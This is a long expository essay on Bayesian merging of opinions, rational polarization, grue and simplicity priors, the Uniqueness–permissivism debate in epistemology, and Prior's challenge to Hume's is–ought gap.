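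Many statisticians have used results like this to answer the complaint that Bayesian methods are subjective. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote that the merging of initially different opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective. If they are right, it doesn't matter much what scientists believe at first, as long as they keep collecting evidence.

The theorem assumes that the data will eventually settle every event in question, so it does not apply to the dispute over whether a spirit is tipping the coin, which no data would ever settle. It also assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's own axioms for rational preference do not require this rule. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that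 without it two people can have compatible opinions and still disagree forever, because their opinions can agree about every finite history and differ only about events nobody could observe in a finite time. The available data then support both opinions equally.

### How long merging takes

The theorem gives no speed. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, a sceptic starts out expecting a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and an optimist about 89%, though neither is at all sure. The coin really lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses they differ by only about one percentage point on the next toss. But dₙ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because they are still about 23 points apart on whether the long-run share of heads is above 64%. The average distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so to halve it they need four times as many tosses. (Strictly, a different theorem covers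 this case, because both people give probability zero to any exact long-run share, including 65%.)

Two people's beliefs can also diverge before they converge. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes and two observations, in which both people expect the first observation to increase their disagreement even though the second is bound to remove it. Growing disagreement therefore does not prove that two people will never agree, and a long dispute may only mean that the evidence is weak.

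The phrase "with Q-probability 1" also doesn't rule out exceptions, because events with probability zero can happen. Each particular endless sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, yet one of them must occur if the tossing never stops. The philosopher Clark Glymour similarly objected that theorems on which Bayesians converge to the truth show only that a Bayesian is certain he will converge, when we wanted to know whether he actually will.

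### Consensus or polarization

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart argue that the theorem assumes a great deal of initial agreement, and that rationality does not require absolute continuity. Even a reasonable person cannot avoid assigning zero probability to some possibilities. For example, a coin's long-run share of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, and there are too many such numbers for each to have a positive probability. Everyone has to assign zero to most of them, and people can choose different ones.

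The condition is also an odd measure of how close two people's beliefs are. If Priya gives an event a probability of 99% and Quentin gives it 1%, their opinions may still merge. If she gives it one in a million and he gives it zero, she can't be certain that they will. The philosopher of science John Earman suggested that agreement about which events have zero probability might partly define a scientific community. This may well describe how scientists work, but Nielsen and Stewart point out that it would make merging within a community true more or less by definition. It would not help two communities that disagree about what is possible.

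Their main theorem covers what happens when absolute continuity fails. They assume that Quentin gives positive probability to every finite run of observations that Priya thinks possible, so that he can learn whatever she can. Any probabilities P can then be split into two parts:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

Here Pᵃ gives probability zero to everything Quentin gives probability zero, while Pˢ gives probability 1 to something he gives probability zero. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on Pᵃ, the part compatible with Quentin's beliefs. Nielsen and Stewart prove that Priya must give probability δ to merging with Quentin and probability 1 − δ to polarizing, where polarizing means that dₙ approaches 1, its largest possible value. She must give probability zero to every result in between, such as dₙ settling at 0.6.

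One of QuantEcon's exercises illustrates this. Priya thinks all biases of a coin are equally likely, whereas Quentin is sure that the coin does not favour heads and thinks all biases from 0 to 0.5 are equally likely. Quentin is certain that their beliefs will merge, since Priya has ruled out nothing he believes possible. Priya thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin favours heads. If it does, her probability that it does will approach 1 while Quentin's stays at zero, so for her δ is one half.

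This kind of polarization can still leave people with similar forecasts. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, Priya and Quentin will eventually differ by only about one percentage point in their forecasts for each toss. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer therefore defined a weaker kind of merging, in which people come to agree about any fixed number of coming observations but perhaps not about the whole future. Weak merging is probably enough for someone who needs forecasts, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the coin favours heads. Similarly, a cosmologist can make reliable forecasts about galaxies without knowing what dark energy is.

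### Evidence that drives people apart

Two people with moderate opinions can also polarize after a single observation. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts consider an election between two parties, each with two possible candidates. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning and the other gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries. The less confident expert considers the first party's nominee the weaker of its two candidates, while the other considers that nominee the strongest in the race. Neither makes a mistake in updating, but their probabilities for that party move to 33% and 67%.

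Nielsen and Stewart give a test for when this happens. Evidence E moves two people further apart on a claim A, in opposite directions, exactly when the initially less confident person's likelihood ratio P(E | A) / P(E | not-A) is below 1 and the more confident person's is above 1. If they start out equally confident, either person can have the ratio below 1, as long as the other's is above 1. In the polling case the ratios are 0.7 and about 1.4. The coin tosses brought Priya and Quentin together because they agreed on how probable the result was under each hypothesis. The pollsters disagree about those probabilities and also have different priors.

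Now suppose the disagreement is about a norm. A government is considering an allowance for parents of young children, and a trial will show whether it leads many of them to leave their jobs. Call this fact D, and let N be the claim that the government ought to pay the allowance. Priya thinks that small children do best with a parent at home, so she gives N a probability of 0.9 if D is true and 0.2 if it is false. Quentin thinks parents and children are better off when parents keep their jobs, so he gives N 0.2 if D is true and 0.9 if it is false. Before the trial both give D a probability of 0.5, so each has the same probability for N:

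0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The trial shows that D is true. Priya's probability for N rises to 0.9 and Quentin's falls to 0.2. If the trial had shown that D is false, hers would have fallen to 0.2 and his would have risen to 0.9. They knew before the trial that any clear result would end their agreement about N.

Priya and Quentin still disagree about N because the trial settles only D, and no observation settles N. Their priors satisfy absolute continuity, since each gives a positive probability to all four combinations of D and N. If an observation could reveal the moral truth, they would come to agree.

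Although they both started at 0.55, they already disagreed about whether it is good for parents to leave work. Until the trial, this happened to make no difference to their overall verdicts. Nielsen and Stewart get the same result with only a coin toss. Two people think a certain event is 10% and 90% likely, and both give 50% to the claim that either the event will happen and the coin will land heads, or neither will happen. Once the coin lands heads, the claim is true only if the event occurs, so their confidence in it moves to 10% and 90%. Perfect Bayesian reasoners can therefore polarize in such cases, but this doesn't show whether Bayesian reasoning explains the polarization psychologists find in experiments.

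### Uncertain evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows exactly what the evidence is. But someone who hears a medical test result over a bad phone line may end up only 80% sure that it was positive. For such cases, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed averaging the probability you would have if the result were positive and the probability you would have if it were negative, weighting each by how likely you now think that result is. If you think a patient is 90% likely to be ill given a positive result and 20% likely given a negative one, his method gives a probability of illness of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%.

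Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extended the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to uncertain evidence that is "solid". Evidence is solid when the experience fixes a person's new probability whatever they thought before, so that, for example, everyone who shares the experience becomes 80% sure that a test was positive. The result needs further conditions, which Stewart and Nielsen set out in full in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. One is that people must not expect their own probabilities to rise or fall on average. Another is a stronger form of absolute continuity, under which an event with a small enough prior probability can't later become probable.

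People's opinions do not generally merge when the evidence is "fluid", meaning that an experience determines only how much their odds change. Where they end up then depends on where they started. Suppose a phone call multiplies the odds of a positive result by 4. Someone who began at 50% moves to 80%, but someone who began at 20% moves only to 50%. If later calls add less and less, so that their combined effect on the odds stays below some fixed limit, the two people can listen forever without agreeing. Huttegger concludes that consensus nearly always emerges in some important special cases, but that we should expect lasting rational disagreement in many others. Much of what people believe about history and politics comes from memory and testimony, which are probably more often fluid than solid.

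### Agreeing on what counts as a pattern

Real people also have a limited ability to calculate. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando studies people whose prior probabilities a computer could calculate, and finds that their opinions merge if they agree on which streams of data are random.

"Random" here has a precise meaning that depends on a person's prior. In the best-known definition, from the mathematician Per Martin-Löf, you test a stream of data for a suspicious pattern at increasingly strict levels. By your own probabilities, a stream has at most a 1 in 2 chance of failing at the first level, 1 in 4 at the second, and so on. A stream is random for you if no test that a computer could carry out rejects it at every level. A stream of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at a third is not random for someone who thinks the coin is fair,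 because it will fail a test that counts heads, but many such streams are random for someone who thinks the coin lands heads a third of the time.

Random streams are therefore unpredictable toss by toss but orderly in the long run. If two people agree on which streams are random, they agree on what regularities to expect from the data. Zaffora Blando proves that if every stream that is random for Priya is also random for Quentin, then Priya should be certain that their beliefs will merge. This holds for all the main definitions of randomness except the weakest, "weak 1-randomness", under which the proportion of heads in a random stream need not settle to any value. If no stream is random for both people, and Quentin gives positive probability to every finite run of data that Priya thinks possible, she should expect them to disagree as much as possible forever.

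The result makes the condition for merging easier to understand, because it shows that computable reasoners who merge already share expectations about the kind of world they are in. It does not make agreement easier to reach, since each of the definitions that work implies absolute continuity, and several are strictly more demanding.

### Grue and the no-free-lunch theorems

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people can't get these expectations from the data alone. An object is "grue" if somebody observes it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the data equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds dug up after that date.

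When the date arrives, someone can dig up an emerald and check its color. But one can then redefine grue with a later date, just as there is always another curve that fits a longer list of points. The preference for green over grue therefore always has to come from something other than the emeralds already seen.

The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman argued that this doesn't make grue an artificial property, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. An object is "bleen" if it is observed before the date and is blue, or if it is not observed before the date and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a date.

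In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a related result about learning methods, one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. He showed that all methods do equally well on cases outside their data if we average over every possible way the world could assign answers to questions, with equal weight on each. Suppose, for example, that there are five emeralds and each is either green or blue, which gives 32 possible colourings. You dig up three and they are all green, so four colourings are still possible. If you treat these four as equally likely, predicting that the last two emeralds are green will get one of them right on average, and so will predicting that both are blue.

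The theorem shows that treating every colouring as equally likely makes learning impossible. Someone who does this will still give the next emerald a 50% chance of being green after seeing a thousand green ones. Someone who instead gives the same weight to every overall proportion of green emeralds will put the chance at 80% after three green ones and 99.9% after a thousand. The theorem doesn't imply that all methods do equally well in the actual world, since there is no reason to think that every colouring is equally likely.

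Both people might describe themselves as completely open-minded, and they agree on which finite batches of emeralds are possible. But with an endless supply, the person who weights colourings equally would be certain that the long-run proportion of green emeralds is exactly one half, while the other person would give that proportion a probability of zero. Nielsen and Stewart's theorem implies that they should expect to polarize, even though each began by trying not to favour anything.

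### Simplicity and the choice of language

A common reply is that people should favour simple hypotheses. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this into a prior by treating each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs data. He gave a program L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of some data is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with those data. A program that prints "green" forever is shorter than a "grue" program, which also has to store a date and switch to "blue" then. If the date takes 20 extra bits, the grue program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the green one.

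Solomonoff's prior also meets the condition that the merging theorem needs. If the data come from a probabilistic law that a k-bit program can calculate, the prior gives every sequence of data at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the law gives it. It therefore never gives zero probability to anything the law allows. With probability 1 under that law, someone who starts with this prior will come to predict as well as someone who knew the law all along. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, but approximations to it still rule out many strange hypotheses.

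However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language with built-in words for "grue" and "bleen" would make the grue program shorter. Solomonoff's defenders answer that a fixed program can translate any program from one language into another, so the two lengths can differ by no more than the length of the translator. This is a good answer in the long run, since people who use different languages will all converge on any law that a computer can calculate. It may not help much in the short run, because a translator of 1,000 bits allows two people's priors to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

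When hypotheses predict the same observations, more data won't bring people with different starting beliefs closer to agreement. Suppose Everett's theory is 10 bits shorter than Bohm's in one language and 10 bits longer in another. People who use the first language will start at about 1,000 to 1 for Everett, and people who use the second at about 1,000 to 1 against. An experiment whose result both theories predict equally well won't change either group's odds.

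Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, shows that any theory, however complicated, can be written as "Ξ = 0" by inventing a symbol Ξ that stands for everything the theory claims. This is as simple as a theory could be. He would require people to state which quantities they can measure directly, and would count only the formulations that preserve those measurements. He argues that nobody can measure Ξ with an ordinary error bar, or grue at the moment of the changeover, so formulations that use them don't qualify.

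This seems a promising way to exclude the worst tricks, and it fits how scientists choose theories. But Scorzato accepts that we can't ask for a proof that theories chosen this way are more likely to make true predictions, since that is Hume's older problem of induction. It is also hard to see how the method would apply to values, because people who disagree about what matters have no agreed list of things to measure.

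### Whether norms can have probabilities

In the child allowance example, Priya and Quentin gave a probability to the claim that the government ought to pay. Some philosophers would object that this makes no sense. If non-cognitivists are right that moral judgments are attitudes like desires or dislikes, the judgment that the government ought to pay can't be true or false, so it can't have a 55% probability of being true.

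People often say that something is probably wrong, and seem to mean it. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 2002 that this is a problem for non-cognitivists, who think moral judgments express attitudes such as dislike rather than beliefs. Someone may be unsure whether eating octopus is a terrible wrong, or quite sure that it is a minor one. How confident they are is separate from how serious they think the wrong is, but a dislike of eating octopus seems to vary only in strength. Non-cognitivists therefore need some account of moral uncertainty, whether or not it obeys the rules of probability.

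Even if moral judgments are beliefs, the mathematics of merging may not apply to basic moral principles. In that mathematics, an event is a set of possible worlds, and its probability is how likely the actual world is to be in that set. Many philosophers think that a basic moral principle, such as that suffering is bad, is true in every possible world if it is true at all. The principle would then have a probability of either 1 or 0 from the start, and no evidence could change that probability. Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they say that an unproved conjecture is probably true, yet they still make such claims. The standard framework may therefore be too narrow for both subjects.

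Even if philosophers solve both problems, Priya and Quentin will still need to know how likely their evidence is if a norm is true and how likely it is if the norm is false. Facts about lobsters may be equally likely whether or not it is wrong to boil them alive, giving a likelihood ratio of 1, as the coin tosses did for the spirit. Priya and Quentin could instead treat people's moral judgments as evidence. If Priya thinks people are more likely to condemn boiling lobsters when it is wrong, a survey showing widespread condemnation should make her more confident that it is wrong. If Quentin thinks people would feel the same disgust either way, the survey should not change his confidence.

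## Whether the same evidence permits only one rational conclusion

Priya and Quentin ended up on opposite sides over the child allowance because they started with different probabilities, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which probabilities to start with. Many epistemologists think at least one of them must have started with the wrong probabilities. They accept Uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a given claim. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes permits several, so two people can disagree without either making a mistake.

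### What Uniqueness rules out

Richard Feldman introduced the thesis, and Roger White published an influential defence of it in 2005. Titelbaum and Kopec point out in *Plausible Permissivism* that White's wording is ambiguous. It could mean that the evidence permits each person only one attitude, which might differ from person to person, or that it permits everybody the same single attitude. White later explained that he meant the same attitude for everybody.

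One of White's early arguments supports only the weaker claim. Suppose that on the same evidence Priya is 70% confident that a defendant is guilty and Quentin is 50% confident, and that both are rational. A new witness then raises Priya's confidence to about 84% and Quentin's to 70%. White asked why Priya shouldn't stay at 70%, since that is now a rational degree of confidence. A permissivist can answer that 70% is now rational for Quentin, given where he started, but that Priya would be ignoring the witness if she stayed there. So Priya can't pick whichever rational answer she likes, but it doesn't follow that she and Quentin must give the same answer.

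Uniqueness is also more demanding for probabilities than for full beliefs. A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, and it is fairly plausible that only one of these is rational given the evidence. It is less plausible that when the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, a probability of 0.71 is irrational. Some philosophers therefore say that the evidence supports one exact probability but rational people only need to come close to it. Ross (2021), in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, defends the thesis only for ideal rationality, which means making no mistakes about what the evidence supports. He allows that people who make subtle mistakes can still be rational to a lesser degree.

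The scope of Uniqueness depends on whether a person's background standards count as part of their evidence. Titelbaum and Kopec use "evidential standards" for whatever determines how someone would respond to any evidence they might receive. For a Bayesian, these are the priors a person has before receiving any evidence. If standards counted as evidence, people with different standards would never have the same evidence, and Uniqueness would not apply to their disagreements. Its defenders want a stronger thesis, so they have to say that only one set of standards is fully rational.

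Titelbaum doubts this because any such set would have to favour "green" over "grue", and Goodman argued that people can't learn to do so from the evidence alone. He concludes that almost any coherent starting probabilities are permissible. Kopec doesn't need to go this far, because he bases his permissivism on people having different goals when they inquire.

### Why two answers might both be rational

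In 2001 the philosopher Gideon Rosen wrote that it should be obvious that reasonable people can disagree even when they have the same evidence. His examples were divided juries and palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It seems harsh to call most of those palaeontologists irrational.

Ross replies that real jurors and scientists never have quite the same evidence. One juror may have learned from experience how liars behave, while another has not. If we stipulate that their evidence is the same, Ross accepts that both are rational to some degree, but he sees no reason to think that both are ideally rational. Smith, in *Unacknowledged Permissivism*, adds that we can easily confuse judging that someone is a reasonable person with judging that this particular belief of theirs is reasonable. So Rosen's examples don't make permissivism obvious, and permissivists need to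 explain how two conflicting answers could both be fully rational.

Thomas Kelly's explanation, which goes back to William James, is that people who form beliefs have two goals, to believe truths and to avoid believing falsehoods. Someone who cared only about believing truths would believe everything, and someone who cared only about avoiding error would believe nothing. Reasonable people are somewhere in between, but not all in the same place. Suppose a true belief is worth T, a false one costs F, and suspending judgment is worth nothing. If a claim has probability p, believing it has an expected value of

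p × T − (1 − p) × F

Two jurors both think that a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty, and both set T at 1. One sets F at 2, so believing that the defendant is guilty has an expected value of 0.4, and that juror believes it. The other sets F at 9, which makes the expected value −1, and suspends judgment.

This explains how one person can believe a claim while another withholds judgment, but not how one can believe it while another believes the opposite. The two jurors agree on the probability, and as long as they think a false belief is at least as bad as a true one is good, neither will believe the defendant is innocent.

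Miriam Schoenfield's account covers the stronger kind of disagreement. She thinks people can reasonably judge evidence by different standards, perhaps because they weigh simplicity and explanatory power differently. In one of her examples, you grew up in a religious community and believe in God, then learn that if you had grown up elsewhere, you would have heard the same arguments and become an atheist. Schoenfield argues that you can rationally keep your belief as long as you live up to your own standards. Ross replies that most people find something worrying about such a belief, and that anyone who accepts Uniqueness will deny that both sets of standards are ideally rational.

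Ross accepts one counterexample to Uniqueness. Suppose God promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't. Whichever you believe, you will be right, so either belief seems rational. Ross therefore restricts Uniqueness to attitudes whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether you hold them. This seems fair, since nobody thinks that what happened to the dinosaurs depends on what we believe about it.

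### White's argument from arbitrariness

White argues that permissivism would make it pointless to weigh the evidence. Suppose a juror thinks that the evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. We can set out White's argument in steps:

1. If the evidence permits both beliefs, it does not determine which one the juror ends up with.
2. Something else must then determine it, such as where she went to school.
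3. That other factor has no connection with whether the defendant is guilty.
4. So weighing the evidence gives her no better chance of a true belief than swallowing a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random.
5. It would be irrational to keep a belief that she knew she had got from such a pill.
6. So the evidence does not permit both beliefs.

White also imagines a student who already has all the evidence on a question she is curious about. She learns that the standards taught at MIT would lead her to answer yes, and those taught at Berkeley would lead her to answer no. If both answers would be rational, she could toss a coin instead of studying for years. The example is less far-fetched than White thought, since the philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard tended to hold different views on the distinction between analytic and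 synthetic truths from those who had studied at Oxford.

Titelbaum and Kopec point out that the student knows more than the people already at MIT and Berkeley, who may never have heard of the other university's standards. A permissivist can say that she should suspend judgment, while the others can rationally disagree with each other.

They also argue that arbitrary factors influence everyone's beliefs, even if Uniqueness is true. In their example, Miriam is choosing between a religious college and an atheist one. Both would teach her only truths about evolution, but so selectively that a rational student who heard nothing else would accept evolution at one and reject it at the other. Her choice is as arbitrary as the choice between MIT and Berkeley, yet nobody thinks this is an objection to following the evidence.

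White thinks the cases differ because most evidence points towards the truth, so someone who receives evidence by chance will usually get the answer right. If two conflicting answers are both rational, he expects about half of the people who reason well to get the answer wrong. Titelbaum and Kopec deny that this follows and give an example to show why.

### The Reasoning Room

Ten people have the same evidence, but each reasons about it in a different way. They receive a series of hypotheses, and each person decides whether the evidence supports the hypothesis or its negation. On each hypothesis, nine people agree and are right, and one disagrees. Nobody can predict who will disagree, but in the long run each person does so 10% of the time.

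If you and a colleague, Ana, each judged 100 hypotheses, each of you would be the odd one out, and wrong, about ten times. You would both be right on about 80 hypotheses and disagree on about 20, with you right on half of those and Ana right on the other half. Despite these disagreements, each of you would be right about 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for a pill that gave you a belief at random.

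Suppose you conclude that hypothesis H is true and put its probability at 90%. You know that somebody in the room disagrees with you, but this is no reason to be less confident, because somebody always does. It is different if you pick a colleague at random and find that she disagrees. If H is true, only one of the other nine people rejects it, so the chance of picking that person was 1/9. If H is false, you are the odd one out and all nine of them reject it. Bayes' rule then gives

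(1/9 × 0.9) / (1/9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.5

So you and she should both now be undecided. If you had found that she agreed with you, you could have been certain of H, because at most one person is ever wrong. The people in the room can therefore have good reasons to change their minds when they talk to each other, even if none of them made a mistake before.

The example answers White's claim that reasoning in a permissive case is no better than taking a random pill, but it does not prove permissivism. Ross objects that assuming more than one of the ten ways of reasoning is ideally rational begs the question, and Titelbaum and Kopec more or less agree. But they use the example to show what would follow if it were permissive, so they think simply denying that it is permissive misses the point.

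A defender of Uniqueness could also say that the ten people don't have the same evidence. Once you reach a conclusion, you know something about your own reasoning that the others don't. Your conclusion would then be like the reading of a thermometer that is right 90% of the time, and two people with different readings have different evidence. This is a natural way to think about the room, and it is hard to see where else the 90% figure could come from.

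Titelbaum and Kopec reply that this would let people turn their mistakes into evidence. If the original evidence supports the negation of H but you judge that it supports H, your misjudgment would make it rational for you to believe H. Counting such judgments as evidence would also greatly weaken Uniqueness. Two scientists with the same data would have different evidence as soon as they had different thoughts about it, and Uniqueness would no longer require them to agree.

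### Disagreements that both sides know about

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman describes a course on religion and rationality that he taught with a colleague. The students held many different religious views, respected one another, and concluded that reasonable people can disagree. Feldman thinks this is a mistake when people have shared all their evidence. As he told an interviewer from the University of Rochester, Uniqueness implies that the beliefs of a Christian and an atheist who have shared all their evidence cannot both be reasonable, however careful and sincere they are.

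The students might reply that the Christian and the atheist have different starting points. Feldman answers that once people have discussed an issue fully, their starting points are open for discussion too, and each person needs a reason to prefer their own. He concludes that if people who are otherwise equals still disagree after sharing all their evidence, they should suspend judgment.

*Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) objects that people with different starting points will usually disagree about what the evidence is, so it is unrealistic to imagine they have shared all of it. For instance, a believer may count a feeling of God's presence as an observation, while an atheist counts it only as a fact about the believer's mind.

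Feldman's demand for reasons may also rule out too much. If someone projects "grue" instead of "green", nobody can give them a reason to change that doesn't already rely on favouring "green". Yet few people would conclude that we should suspend judgment about the colour of the next emerald. Titelbaum and Kopec suggest that standards may not need supporting evidence, because they are the point of view from which a person judges evidence. But they admit to some unease, because it is hard to treat your own standards as having authority over what you believe while regarding other people's as equally good.

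Smith tries to keep permissivism without this difficulty. She thinks it is probably irrational to believe something while thinking that a conflicting belief is just as rational on the same evidence. Permissivism clashes with this rule only if people can rationally recognise that the evidence permits both beliefs, and Smith thinks they never can. On her view, two people who disagree can both be rational, but only if neither thinks the other is rational.

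Smith's example is the long disagreement between the philosophers Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis about whether free will is compatible with determinism. Van Inwagen greatly respected Lewis, but he concluded that he himself must have some insight he couldn't put into words, rather than that they had both responded rationally to the same evidence.

White had already objected to views of this kind, arguing that a rational belief should survive learning what the evidence really supports. Smith replies that rational beliefs often depend on ignorance. For instance, you can rationally believe something false until you learn the fact that refutes it. This is a good reply, but her view won't help Feldman's students, who wanted to keep their religious beliefs while calling each other reasonable. It also conflicts with Titelbaum and Kopec's view of the Reasoning Room, where everyone knows that someone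 else has rationally reached the opposite conclusion.

### Where permission would end

Most permissivists think that the evidence rules out some answers. Suppose it permits any probability between 0.6 and 0.8 for some claim. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* asks why 0.8 is permissible and 0.800001 is not. Permissivists often say that evidence can be too thin to fix a single number, but to set this range it would have to fix two, one at each end. Appealing to standards raises the same problem, because permissivists would still have to explain why one way of weighing simplicity is permissible and a very slightly different way is not.

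The permissivist's obvious reply is that the range has vague edges, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. The paper uses principles from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to argue that permission can't be vague. Suppose that 0.7 is clearly permissible and 0.81 is a borderline case. The paper argues that you ought not to choose a borderline option when you can choose a clearly permissible one. So you ought not to choose 0.81, which means that it isn't a borderline case.

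The argument must exclude two other possibilities. The first is that an attitude is on the border between permissible and required, but that attitude would be clearly permissible, since whatever is required is also permissible. The second is that every attitude is on the border between permissible and forbidden, which would leave you no safe choice. The paper rejects this as a kind of dilemma, no more acceptable than a case in which every option is forbidden. If the argument works, the permissivist must accept a sharp edge and explain why it is where it is.

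The argument seems to prove too much. A dinner guest may arrive a few minutes late but not three hours late, and there is surely a grey area in between. By the paper's reasoning there can't be one, since arriving on time is clearly permissible. The paper accepts the conclusion that nothing can be vaguely permissible, but that conclusion is a good reason to doubt the step from "you ought to choose the safe option" to "the other option is forbidden".

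Sophie Horowitz argues that permissivists can't explain the value of being rational by saying that it leads to accurate beliefs. Her objection to permissible ranges doesn't depend on vagueness. Suppose again that the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and that Priya's probability is 0.79. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, she should expect moving to 0.81, which is forbidden, to increase her inaccuracy by 0.0004, and moving to 0.61, which is permissible, to increase it by 0.0324. So Priya should expect the irrational answer to be more accurate than the rational one.

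A permissivist can avoid all these problems by requiring only that people have coherent probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. The new paper acknowledges this, but objects that someone with all your evidence could then rationally be almost sure that the moon is made of cheese. Titelbaum is willing to accept that sort of consequence. Permissivists who aren't have not yet given a good account of which beliefs a body of evidence permits.

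### Philosophical and moral disagreements

Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, tests both views on philosophy, where clever people have disagreed for centuries about arguments they all know. If Uniqueness is true and the rival camps reason equally well in general and have the same evidence, at least one camp must have reasoned badly in this case, and nothing about their abilities suggests which. Anyone who wants to say their own camp reasoned well must find some way in which it is superior or give up Uniqueness.

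Permissivism allows that people who disagree may all have reasoned well, but Walker argues that this helps less than it seems, because philosophers also disagree about which view is true, and often there are more than two views. Suppose three camps defend incompatible theories of what makes actions right. At most one theory is true, so if no camp is more likely than the others to have found it, each has at most a one-in-three chance of being right. Even if every camp reasoned faultlessly, each would have to admit that its theory is probably false.

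Uniqueness would not end these disputes in practice either. If it is true, at most one of the three camps has responded rationally to the evidence, but it does not identify which one, so each could accept Uniqueness and blame the other two. If they all followed Feldman's advice and suspended judgment, they would agree with one another without having settled on a moral theory.

The agreement we find among people also doesn't show that Uniqueness is true. Titelbaum and Kopec suggest that evolution may have given humans similar standards, and that standards could vary more among other thinking creatures. If so, a reasoner with a very different history could have all our evidence, reason perfectly and still disagree with us.

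Permissivists claim only that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion, so permissivism about some factual questions does not imply permissivism about moral ones. But some of their arguments also apply to moral questions. People can differ in how much they fear holding a false moral belief, and in how they weigh a simple moral theory against one that fits more of our judgments about particular cases.

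But the Reasoning Room doesn't apply so easily to moral questions. The people in the room know they are right 90% of the time because the group has a track record, whereas nobody has a list of correct moral answers against which to score anyone's moral reasoning. Titelbaum and Kopec also argue that evolution has probably made our everyday standards reliable. Their example is the human visual system, which seems to assume that light comes from above. An animal that made the wrong assumption about light would soon get into trouble, but it is much less clear what would happen to one with false moral standards. White's comparison with the random pill is therefore harder to answer in ethics than in palaeontology.

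Uniqueness may not apply to moral judgments. It covers only attitudes such as belief, disbelief and degrees of confidence, and if non-cognitivists are right, moral judgments are not beliefs. When asked whether ethical disagreements differ from empirical ones, Feldman made his reply conditional on ethical questions having genuine answers. Even if moral judgments are beliefs, people who agree on them may still care about different things. Ruling that out would take a separate principle that the evidence permits only one set of desires, and the arguments for Uniqueness about belief don't establish that principle.

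## Whether facts can settle values, and whether values help settle facts

In 1739 David Hume complained that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly switch to "ought" in every sentence. He asked them to explain the change, because it seemed "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce an "ought" from claims of a completely different kind.

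Philosophers often call the is–ought gap Hume's Law and treat it as the logical claim that purely factual premises never entail a normative conclusion. For example, the estimate that a higher minimum wage would leave 400,000 fewer people in poverty doesn't entail that Congress ought to raise the minimum wage. The conclusion would follow if we added that Congress ought to do whatever reduces poverty, but that premise is normative.

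### Prior's dilemma

The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law early in his career and then published an argument against it in 1960. Charles Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, presents it as a pair of short arguments. The first is:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because if a claim is true, then "either this claim or another one" is true as well, whatever the other one is. The second argument is:

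1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, by elimination. Prior asks whether the either-or sentence is normative, and Hume's Law seems to fail either way. If the sentence is normative, the first argument goes from a fact to a normative conclusion. If it isn't, the second argument does, because both of its premises are then factual.

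Nobody could learn anything about ethics from these arguments. The first supports the either-or sentence only because tea-drinking is common, and a premise of the second is that it isn't. If you stop believing the claim about tea, you have no reason to keep believing the either-or sentence unless you already had some reason to think New Zealanders ought to be shot. But Hume's Law allows no exceptions, so its defenders need a more careful version.

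### How Russell repairs Hume's Law

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell treats Hume's law as one of several similar principles, most of which hardly anyone doubts. One is that claims about the past never entail claims about the future. Prior's trick works here too, since "it rained yesterday" entails "either it rained yesterday or it will snow tomorrow". Most people would conclude that the principle needs better wording, not that they can deduce the future from the past.

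Russell's repair starts from a standard way of interpreting "ought", which lists all the ways the world could be and marks some of them as ideal. "People ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. Russell counts a sentence as normative if moving the marks can turn it from true to false. "Tea-drinking is common in England" stays true wherever we put the marks, so it is factual. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" becomes false as soon as we mark a world in which one of them is unharmed, so it is normative.

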